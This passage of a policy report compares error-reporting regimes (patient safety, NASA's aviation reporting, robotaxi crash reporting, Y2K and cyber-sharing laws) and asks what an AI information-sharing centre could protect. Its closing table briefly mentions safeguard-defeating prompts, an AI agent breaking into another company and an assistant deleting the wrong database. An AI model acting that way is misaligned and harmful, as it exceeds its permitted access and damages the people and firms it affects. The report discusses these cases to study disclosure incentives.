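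By 2019 more than half of American general hospitals were working with a patient safety organisation, according to the health department's inspector general, and most of those hospitals considered the work valuable. This is evidence that protecting reports can attract hospitals, though they also had other reasons to join. Their opinions are not proof that patients suffered fewer injuries.

### Protected reporting in Denmark and no-fault payment in Sweden and New Zealand

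Since 2004, Denmark has required hospital staff to report adverse events. An employer cannot discipline staff for making a report, and regulators and prosecutors cannot use it as grounds for action against them. They can still act on bad care if they learn of it elsewhere, such as from a patient's complaint. The number of reports grew from thousands in the first year to well over 100,000 a year within a decade, partly because the government extended the system to general practice and municipal care.

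Denmark compensates patients through a body separate from the one that receives error reports. Under this scheme, which began in 1992, patients do not have to prove negligence, so staff who report an error are not giving them evidence they need to be paid. The American Act is meant to separate reporting from compensation by keeping reports secret, but patients still have to prove fault.

Denmark modelled its payment scheme on Sweden's, which dates from 1975. Swedish patients claim from an insurer that the regional governments fund. They usually have to show that the injury was avoidable, for example because an experienced specialist would have treated them differently, but they do not have to show that anyone was careless. The term "no-fault" is slightly misleading for this scheme because reviewers still judge the quality of the care. The reviewers do not have to decide who was to blame,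 and a separate authority supervises and investigates health staff. Patients can still sue, but few do.

New Zealand has a public fund that covers far more than the American scheme for vaccine injuries. Since 1974, it has paid for accidental injuries of almost every kind, and people cannot sue for compensation for any injury it covers. For years, patients injured by medical care generally had to prove that a health professional had made an error, or show that their injury was both rare and severe, to qualify. Parliament removed these tests in 2005, and the fund now covers injuries caused by treatment, except for the treatment's ordinary consequences.

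Claims rose after fault was removed from the definition of a covered injury. Doctors had less reason to resist a claim that no longer accused anyone of a mistake, but the new definition also covered more injuries, so the increase can't be attributed to removing fault alone. Claims for payment also differ from safety reports, since many injured patients still never claim and a fund that relies only on claims will have no record of near misses.

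Patients in these countries give up the chance of a very large award in return for a simpler claim. They also lose much of the information that discovery can reveal. In New Zealand, an independent commissioner makes up for some of this loss by investigating patients' complaints, and can refer serious cases for prosecution. If a country removed lawsuits without creating such an investigator, patients would be paid but might not learn what went wrong.

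### More reports and fewer injuries

The number of reports depends on how many incidents occur and what share of them staff report. Staff reported 2,660 incidents in the year before Michigan's disclosure programme began and 15,650 seven years later. If the share reported rose from 5 to 35 percent, for example, the true number of incidents fell from about 53,000 to 45,000, but if the share rose only to 25 percent, the true number grew to about 63,000. The hospital's definition included any event or concern that reached its risk managers, so most of these reports may have involved no injury.

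The increase also began before the programme, with reports rising from 360 in the 1998 financial year to 2,622 in 2000. The largest percentage increase after 2001 came in 2005, when reports doubled. Kachalia and colleagues conclude only that linking the reporting system to open disclosure did not stop staff from reporting. This is useful to know because staff might have kept quiet once a report could lead the hospital to admit fault.

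To count injuries without relying on anyone's willingness to report them, researchers usually check a random sample of medical records for harm caused by care. In two countries with no-fault compensation, they found such harm in 12.9 percent of admissions (New Zealand, 1998) and about 12 percent (Sweden, early 2000s). A similar review in England, where patients have to prove negligence, found it in 10.8 percent. The reviewers used somewhat different definitions, so the ranking means little, but there is no sign that care is much safer or much more dangerous in the no-fault countries. Critics of no-fault payment expect it to be more dangerous because they think doctors will become careless when they cannot be sued.

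American research gives only limited support to the fear that hospitals will take less care if they face less liability. Mello and other researchers reviewed 37 studies in 2020, and most found no significant link between a greater risk of malpractice liability and better care. Zabinski and Black later found that preventable injuries in hospitals increased after several states capped damages, so liability may prevent some injuries. But caps reduce what hospitals pay without adding a reporting system or compensating more patients, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a complete no-fault scheme.

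People also stay silent for reasons other than fault. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that most harm comes from failures in teams and systems, and that people naturally minimise a mistake and hope it will pass. A nurse in New Zealand who cannot be sued may still fear an angry colleague, a disciplinary hearing or a newspaper story.

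If the payment programmes make care safer, their investigations are probably the reason. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* that an inquiry focused on safety and free from the delays of litigation is more likely to uncover dangerous systems and unprofessional conduct. Boothman helped build the Michigan programme, so he is not neutral, but a hospital that investigates within weeks can fix a problem sooner than one that waits for a trial. A better test would use randomly chosen records to compare injury rates before and after a programme starts. Getting hospitals to publish such measurements may be difficult. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm*, which proposes standard measures for these programmes, lists as one obstacle the worry that measuring performance will create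 legal risk.

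## Accident investigation without blame in aviation and self-driving cars

Hospitals that admit errors often use a single investigation to learn from an injury and to decide whether to compensate the patient. Aviation gives these tasks to separate institutions. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and courts decide who owes damages. Regulators of self-driving cars have adopted only parts of this system.

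### A pilot's report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that this airline quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines. According to AOPA, an association of American pilots, the airline had reported the incident, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it did not know what to do with the information.

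The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975 and soon handed the reports over to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA does not let the programme's analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

Suppose a pilot mishears a controller, descends 1,000 feet too low and passes close to another aircraft. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens if she reports this to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System:

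1. She sends NASA a form, online or by post. One strip of the form carries her name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether she has described a crime or an accident. It passes crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the NTSB, in both cases with her name attached and with a copy to the FAA.
3. If her report describes neither, NASA may call her with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
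4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify her or the other people she mentions. It alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes selected reports in a database.

The FAA promises not to seek her report or use it to penalise her. If it learns about the descent in another way, such as from radar, it may still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence provided that she reported within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that suggests she is not competent to fly.

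These conditions can be stricter than they look. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which a pilot lost the waiver because his conduct, though not deliberate, was ruled not to be inadvertent either. The NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, upheld the ruling.

NASA keeps pilots' reports confidential, which removes most of the reputational risk that can keep companies quiet about near misses. The FAA also gives pilots a personal benefit for reporting. Confidentiality takes little away from victims, because near misses injure nobody and the reporting system excludes accidents.

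### What the number of reports can show

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 94,302 reports in 2017, according to AOPA. It has collected over 1.4 million since 1976 and issued more than 6,000 safety alerts. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. AOPA credits the system with the sterile cockpit rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

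This is good evidence that people will report mistakes when they trust whoever receives the reports. It does not show how often mistakes happen, because several people may report the same event and pilots have more reason to file if they think the FAA has noticed their error. As with the hospital reports in Michigan, the total could rise because danger has increased or because people have become more willing to report.

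The totals also cannot show how many crashes the system has prevented. After the TWA accident, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and aircraft, training and radar have improved since then. The alerts and the sterile cockpit rule are more persuasive evidence because researchers can trace them from a reported problem to a change in practice.

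### Accident reports and damages suits

If the two aircraft had collided, the NTSB would have investigated and published a report with its view of the probable cause. U.S. law prohibits using any part of such a report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident.

One reason for the ban is that jurors might adopt the board's opinion even though nobody has cross-examined the people who formed it. Another is that the board depends on help from the companies involved. It invites airlines, manufacturers and unions to lend it technical experts, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. Companies would probably help less freely if the result could decide a lawsuit against them.

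Injured people can still use the facts from an investigation in court. Alan Armstrong Law, an aviation law firm, quotes a board regulation that exempts investigators' factual reports from the ban. These reports may contain measurements, maintenance records and descriptions of the wreckage. Plaintiffs' experts can use them to form their own opinions, but they have to be careful about what they cite. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a court excluded both a board report and the parts of an expert's statement based on it. Plaintiffs may also have to wait a long time for the board to release data or wreckage.

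The NTSB investigates some road accidents too. The family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver of a car that had crashed into her home (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The next month, the board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Tesla could show a jury the pedal data but not the board's conclusion about probable cause, so the ban might help the family more than the company in this case.

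Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international treaty on civil aviation, similarly makes prevention the only purpose of an accident investigation, which must be separate from any proceedings to assign blame or liability. Investigators may not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for purposes other than safety unless a designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to the current and future investigations. The Annex does not stop courts or prosecutors from holding their own inquiries, and governments can notify the UN's aviation agency that their practice differs.

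Investigators can still disagree over something that looks a lot like blame. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, the NTSB publicly complained that the Ethiopian report included too little about the pilots' performance.

### What the system missed about the Boeing 737 MAX

That crash was the second involving a 737 MAX in five months, after one in Indonesia in October 2018. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so pilots did not know about the system and could not report flaws in it.

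A crew had survived the same malfunction in the Indonesian aircraft the night before it crashed. The pilots regained control by switching off part of the automatic system, but their maintenance entry did not mention this or the stall warning that had lasted the whole flight. As in 1974, the people who most needed to know about a near miss did not get a full account of it.

After the first crash, American pilots did use NASA's system. One captain reported that the flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient". By December 2018 the FAA had estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash therefore resulted partly from how the FAA responded to information it already had.

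Boeing's concealment had begun earlier. In November 2016 its chief technical pilot learned that engineers had extended MCAS to work at low speeds. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change, and the group left MCAS out of its training report. A month before the pilot's discovery, the FAA had issued its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016). It gives guidance to manufacturers that choose to disclose apparent breaches of FAA rules, so it is of little use when a company prefers not to disclose them.

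Fear of lawsuits for damages does not seem to have been the main reason for Boeing's silence. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training proved necessary. Protecting Boeing's reports from use in court would not have removed this incentive.

In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including $500 million for victims' families and $1.77 billion for airlines, to settle a criminal fraud charge. The following year a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot. A judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025, after the company reached a new agreement with prosecutors.

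### Crash reports for self-driving cars

A robotaxi has no driver who could report safety problems as pilots do to NASA, and the company that operates it may hold the only complete record of a crash. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems. Automated driving systems do all the driving under certain conditions. Driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to pay attention.

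NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current version, which applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

| What happened | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report on this ground alone |
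| Less serious crash with property damage | By the 15th of the next month, if it meets further conditions | No report |
| Near miss without contact | No report | No report |

The 106 companies currently under the order must report even an unverified allegation of a crash. NHTSA expects about 9,600 initial and updated reports a year. It declined to require reports of near misses because they would increase the burden on companies and because it wants reports likely to lead to investigations. If a robotaxi brakes just in time to miss a child, the incident therefore does not appear in the federal data, although it might reveal the same flaw as a collision.

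NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of what happened. Other developers would probably learn most from these details. Companies also do not have to report how far their cars drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them. This gives manufacturers of driver-assistance systems an incentive to collect less data, since doing so could improve their apparent safety record.

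NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports keeping the reports mandatory. Federal officials are also preparing rules on how autonomous cars must behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### Cruise's incomplete account

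On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met regulators the next day and told them about the collision but not the dragging. Lawyers the company later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff had planned to play the full video and let officials see it for themselves, but internet problems disrupted some showings and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its written report to NHTSA. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. Cruise later admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

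| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of closer supervision |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000, with prosecution deferred |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million or more that Cruise reportedly paid the woman. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more than either. It stopped its driverless service across the country, and General Motors, which had spent over $10 billion on the company, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. The dragging would have damaged Cruise even without the concealment, so the concealment was only part of the reason for the collapse. But California's officials cited the missing information when they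 suspended the permits, and the power to stop a company operating is a stronger threat than a fine of this size.

Cruise had to file its first report within a day. NHTSA has since removed that deadline, which gives companies longer to check their facts, but more time would not have helped Cruise because so many of its employees already knew what had happened.

### The missing data in the Benavides case

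In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" showing what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. Tesla said it did not have the data when lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family later asked for it.

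The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives both sides' explanations for the missing data snapshot. Tesla said it had searched its indexes for the car's identifiers, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. In 2024 they obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered the snapshot, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

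The plaintiffs wanted the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered the company to pay for recovering the data. A Tesla engineer had testified that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company clumsy and denied any impropriety.

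Both sides thought the recovered data helped their case. A video made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at 116 feet, which at 62 mph is roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla argued that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him.

According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, data from McGee's earlier drives also showed that Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times in three months because he ignored its warnings, including once on the day of the crash. He could turn it back on by putting the car in park and then back into drive. The plaintiffs' expert said a longer wait before he could turn it back on would have prevented the crash.

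In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. It is hard to tell how much the missing data contributed to the verdict. Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect. The two experts in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) instead emphasised Tesla's marketing and its failure to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

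In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no basis when the driver was mainly at fault. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, also sided with Tesla. He and two other attorneys general want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. As of its latest update in July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending.

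The verdict may make evidence in later cases less public. Angulo and the Benavides family turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted people to know how Tesla had treated them, but other plaintiffs have accepted one. The Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026) says that Tesla confidentially settled a lawsuit in September 2026 over a fatal crash into a fire engine in California, and that it has settled cases faster since the verdict. The hacker who found the snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a car today. Future victims may therefore depend more on Tesla's own searches.

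### Insurers and inspectors in Britain

British law is meant to get victims of self-driving cars paid before anyone settles who was legally responsible. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer must compensate people injured in an accident that the car caused while driving itself. Victims do not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

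If a scheme like this had covered the Cruise accident, the woman could have claimed from the robotaxi's insurer for the injuries the robotaxi caused, without needing the video. The insurer would have needed the video to recover its money from the developer, so the developer would still have had a reason to withhold it. But an insurer has more money and expertise than an injured pedestrian and can spread the cost of obtaining data over many claims.

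The scheme would not have covered the Benavides crash, because it applies only to vehicles that the government recognises as able to drive themselves, and Autopilot needs an attentive driver. In Britain, the victims would have claimed against McGee and his insurer in the ordinary way, and might have had to sue Tesla to establish its share of the blame.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds government inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without establishing blame or liability. They have powers to obtain evidence, so unlike NASA they do not depend on people volunteering it. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold certain safety information from the authorities or to give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. A British company that behaved as Cruise did could therefore be prosecuted, even though the inspectors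 assign no blame.

Much of this is not yet in force. In August 2025 only the Act's general provisions were, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (2025). The rules on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*). A government request for evidence on insurance, data collection and incident investigation closed in March (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026), and a consultation on safety principles ran until September. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Until then, nobody can tell how readily manufacturers will hand over the data that insurers need to get their money back.

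## Legal protection for sharing warnings about cyberattacks and the year 2000 bug

Britain plans to get safety information from car makers partly by punishing those that withhold it. In the United States, Congress has instead offered legal protection to companies that choose to share what they know, in 1998 about the year 2000 bug and in 2015 about cyberattacks.

### The 1998 Act

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer might read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. Companies hesitated to tell customers whether their products would handle the date correctly, because they feared lawsuits if their assurances proved wrong. As Burton recounts in *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act*, the White House sent Congress a bill in July 1998 to protect companies that shared such information in good faith.

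The *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* became law in October 1998. Its first protection covered companies that made false statements by mistake. A customer suing over a false statement had to show that the statement was important and that the company knew it was false, meant to mislead, or was reckless about its accuracy. The proof had to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

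The second protection covered written statements that a company labelled as a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". A private plaintiff generally could not use such a statement against the company to prove that its contents were true. Suppose a manufacturer warned hospitals in a labelled letter that the clocks in its drug pumps would fail in January. A hospital suing over the pumps would have to prove the fault in another way, such as by testing a pump. It could arguably still use the letter to show when the manufacturer knew about the fault, since the Act excluded the letter only as proof that its contents were true.

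Federal agencies could also make special requests for information. They had to keep the answers confidential, and nobody could use the answers in a civil lawsuit, but agencies and plaintiffs could still get the same facts through other legal means.

The Act left several kinds of claim alone:

- Regulators could still use the disclosures in enforcement cases.
- Investors could still sue over statements in securities filings.
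- Consumers could still sue over what a seller had told them in an advertisement or offer.
- Customers could still sue over the failure itself, as opposed to what the company had said about it.

Under the last exclusion, a manufacturer whose pumps failed still owed damages for the harm, so the Act did not give it immunity from lawsuits over the failure. Congress limited some of those lawsuits in a separate law in 1999.

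Officials who had pushed for the 1998 Act credited it with making companies more forthcoming, but no study seems to have isolated its effect. Two months before it passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission had told listed companies what to disclose about their readiness. Large customers were also pressing suppliers for answers, and everyone faced the same deadline. Companies would probably have disclosed more in 1999 than in 1998 even without the new protection.

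### How the 2015 Act works

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers a narrower kind of information. Suppose a bank finds malicious software on its network sending customers' data to an unfamiliar internet address. Under *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the U.S. Code, which contains the Act, the bank can warn others as follows:

1. It picks out the "cyber threat indicators", such as the address and the method the attackers used to get past its security. It can also share a defensive measure, such as a filter that blocks the software.
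2. It removes personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.
3. It sends the warning to another company, a state or local government, or the federal government, and can restrict what recipients do with it. To be safe from lawsuits when it tells the federal government electronically, it generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).
4. Recipients can use the warning to protect their own systems and, within the bank's restrictions, pass it on.

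If someone sues the bank for sharing the warning, a court must promptly dismiss the case. Under the U.S. Code, the Act also creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one. The bank's customers can still sue over the theft of their data, because the Act doesn't protect the bank from liability for poor security that may have let the attackers in.

Government agencies must withhold the bank's warning from anyone who asks for it under federal or state public-records laws. Giving the warning to the federal government does not waive trade secrecy or legal privilege. Regulators cannot use the warning to take action against the bank's lawful activities, although the U.S. Code lets them use it when writing general cybersecurity rules.

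Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an exchange of information can be evidence of one. The Act therefore allows companies to share threat indicators and help each other respond to attacks. It does not allow them to fix prices, divide up customers, organise boycotts or exchange plans about future competition. The legal risk was probably small even before the Act, because in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law.

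According to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024, the Justice Department reported that some companies still believed, despite both assurances, that sharing might raise legal and competitive problems, including antitrust ones. Some also expected cooperating with law enforcement to bring trouble from regulators. Yet senior prosecutors could not recall using information shared under the Act as evidence in any criminal case.

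### Who shared, and whether it helped

DHS runs a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, that passes warnings between computers in real time. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives its yearly figures. (CISA here is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that operates the service.)

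| Year | Companies and other non-federal participants | Federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 2020 | 252 | 52 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 129 | 21 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 117 | 18 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 71 | 17 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 87 | 18 | 10.3 |

The legal protections did not change during these years, so they cannot explain why non-federal participation grew and then fell by about two-thirds. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the inspector general blames inadequate outreach for the failure to recruit more participants, and that an earlier review reached the same conclusion.

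The volume of warnings depended on one or two contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because a private cybersecurity platform joined in March and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections, one for federal agencies and one for all participants. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been roughly 2 million.

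The Act may have contributed to this pattern, because it bars federal agencies from requiring companies to share indicators in order to receive them. A company can therefore receive others' warnings without sharing any, and so avoid the work and legal advice that sharing involves.

Sharing more indicators does not necessarily improve protection. The Commerce Department complained that many indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. One Treasury security team received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Energy Department's industry partners were tired of receiving so many warnings. DHS inspectors found limited progress on quality in 2020 and again in 2022.

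For the 2025 report, the inspector general approached 135 participants and heard from only 10. Those 10 called the service useful, but they may have been the most satisfied. The service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024.

These figures cover one government service, and companies also share through private groups, by email and in person. *Cybersecurity* (2025), by the US government's audit office, GAO, concludes that policies and actions under the Act have helped sharing. It says the Act led to automated tools that companies previously lacked. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that DHS was already building the automated service under other powers before the Act passed. The Act may still have reassured companies that were considering joining the service,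 but it is hard to say how many.

### What happened when the protection lapsed

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that lawmakers renewed it on 12 November, but it lapsed again for several days after 30 January. President Trump signed the next renewal on 3 February, and it applied retroactively to the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

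At the start of December 2026, the Act was therefore still in force but due to expire within days. A longer extension has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it because he wants to add a ban on the government pressuring social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). In November, three dozen business groups asked Congress to act, citing the threat from AI (Geller, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026).

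The lapse tested how companies behave without the protection. The Congressional Research Service had warned that they might share less and that the market for some security services might collapse. Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations exchange warnings, saw almost no effect on sharing among its members and said this sharing had grown steadily for years (Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*). Michael Daniel, who leads a similar group for cybersecurity companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

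Both men run established groups whose members already trust each other, and neither published figures. The lapse also lasted only six weeks, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection. It suggests that existing networks can survive a brief loss of protection, but it is weak evidence about companies deciding whether to join one, which is the position most AI developers would be in.

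### Why breach investigators write less down

The bank usually learns why its defences failed from a forensic investigation after the breach, not from a list of hostile internet addresses, and it has good reason to worry about who will read the findings. To keep them confidential, it may be able to rely on attorney-client privilege and on a related rule that protects documents lawyers and their consultants prepare for a lawsuit. Companies often have their lawyers hire the investigators to get these protections.

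*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz, the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff and the computer scientist Daniel Woods, is based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. It reports that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, restrict who at the company can see the findings, and sometimes ask them not to write a report. The staff repairing the network may then have to rely on their memory of a phone call. Insurers also learn less about which defences work.

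Court rulings encourage this caution. In 2020 a federal magistrate judge ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a forensic report on a breach that had affected about 100 million Americans. Capital One's lawyers had overseen the work, but the bank already had a contract with the same investigators for similar services. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that it wanted the report for purposes beyond the lawsuit. In an earlier case, the retailer Target had more success keeping its findings from plaintiffs because it ran two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers. A company that shares its findings widely, as is good safety practice, risks having to give them to plaintiffs.

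Interviews cannot establish how many breaches happened because a company failed to learn from an earlier one. But people in several professions described the same practices, and the lawyers had an obvious reason for them. These accounts are more direct evidence that litigation limits learning than any the AI industry has produced so far.

The 2015 Act does little about the problem. Its rule that sharing does not waive privilege covers only indicators and defensive measures given to the federal government, not a full forensic report or anything a company sends a competitor. Congress could instead protect post-breach analysis whether or not a lawyer commissioned it, much as it protects hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations. A company could then let its engineers read the report without weakening its legal position. Plaintiffs would keep access to the logs but lose the clearest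 explanation of them, and courts would probably have to decide which documents qualify, as they have with hospitals.

### An information sharing centre for AI

Health-ISAC is one of many information sharing and analysis centres, which collect warnings from an industry's members and distribute them. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a centre devoted to AI. DHS would lead the centre, which would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks.

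*AI Security Priorities* describes a broader system through which AI developers, other industries and government would share threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons. The experts consulted for the paper ranked this system second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among possible improvements to AI security. But threat intelligence and incident reports create very different legal risks, and existing law protects them unequally. The table applies the 2015 Act's definitions to information an AI developer might have.

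| What the developer could share | Would the 2015 Act protect the sharing? | Who looks responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses of hackers trying to steal a model | Yes | The hackers |
| A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards | Arguably, as a way past a security control | The attacker, and partly the developer |
| Signs that a rival is copying a model by training on its answers (a distillation attack) | Unclear | The rival |
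| Technical traces of an AI agent that broke into another company | Probably | The developer |
| What staff knew before that break-in | Probably not | The developer |
| An assistant's habit of deleting the wrong database | Probably not | The developer |

It is unclear whether the Act covers distillation, because a rival that distils a model may break only the terms of service, and the Act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should add distillation attacks. He favours a medium-term renewal in the meantime.

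A developer has much less reason to hide an attack by outsiders than a defect in its own system. When outsiders are to blame, two terms in the disclosure rule are low: the chance of paying damages after a warning (r) and the harm to the company's reputation (c). The benefit (b) may be high if other companies send warnings in return. A developer that reports the deletion problem is describing its own defect to competitors and possible witnesses, and gets less in return. An AI centre could therefore exchange thousands of hostile internet addresses and still receive no useful reports of agents acting outside their limits.

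Some cases fall between the two. A developer whose model has been stolen is a victim, but it may also have ignored a warning about its security. The details that would help others most, such as which control failed and for how long, are also the ones a plaintiff would want. If companies remove these details before sharing, recipients will get more indicators that lack context, a problem the Commerce Department complained about.

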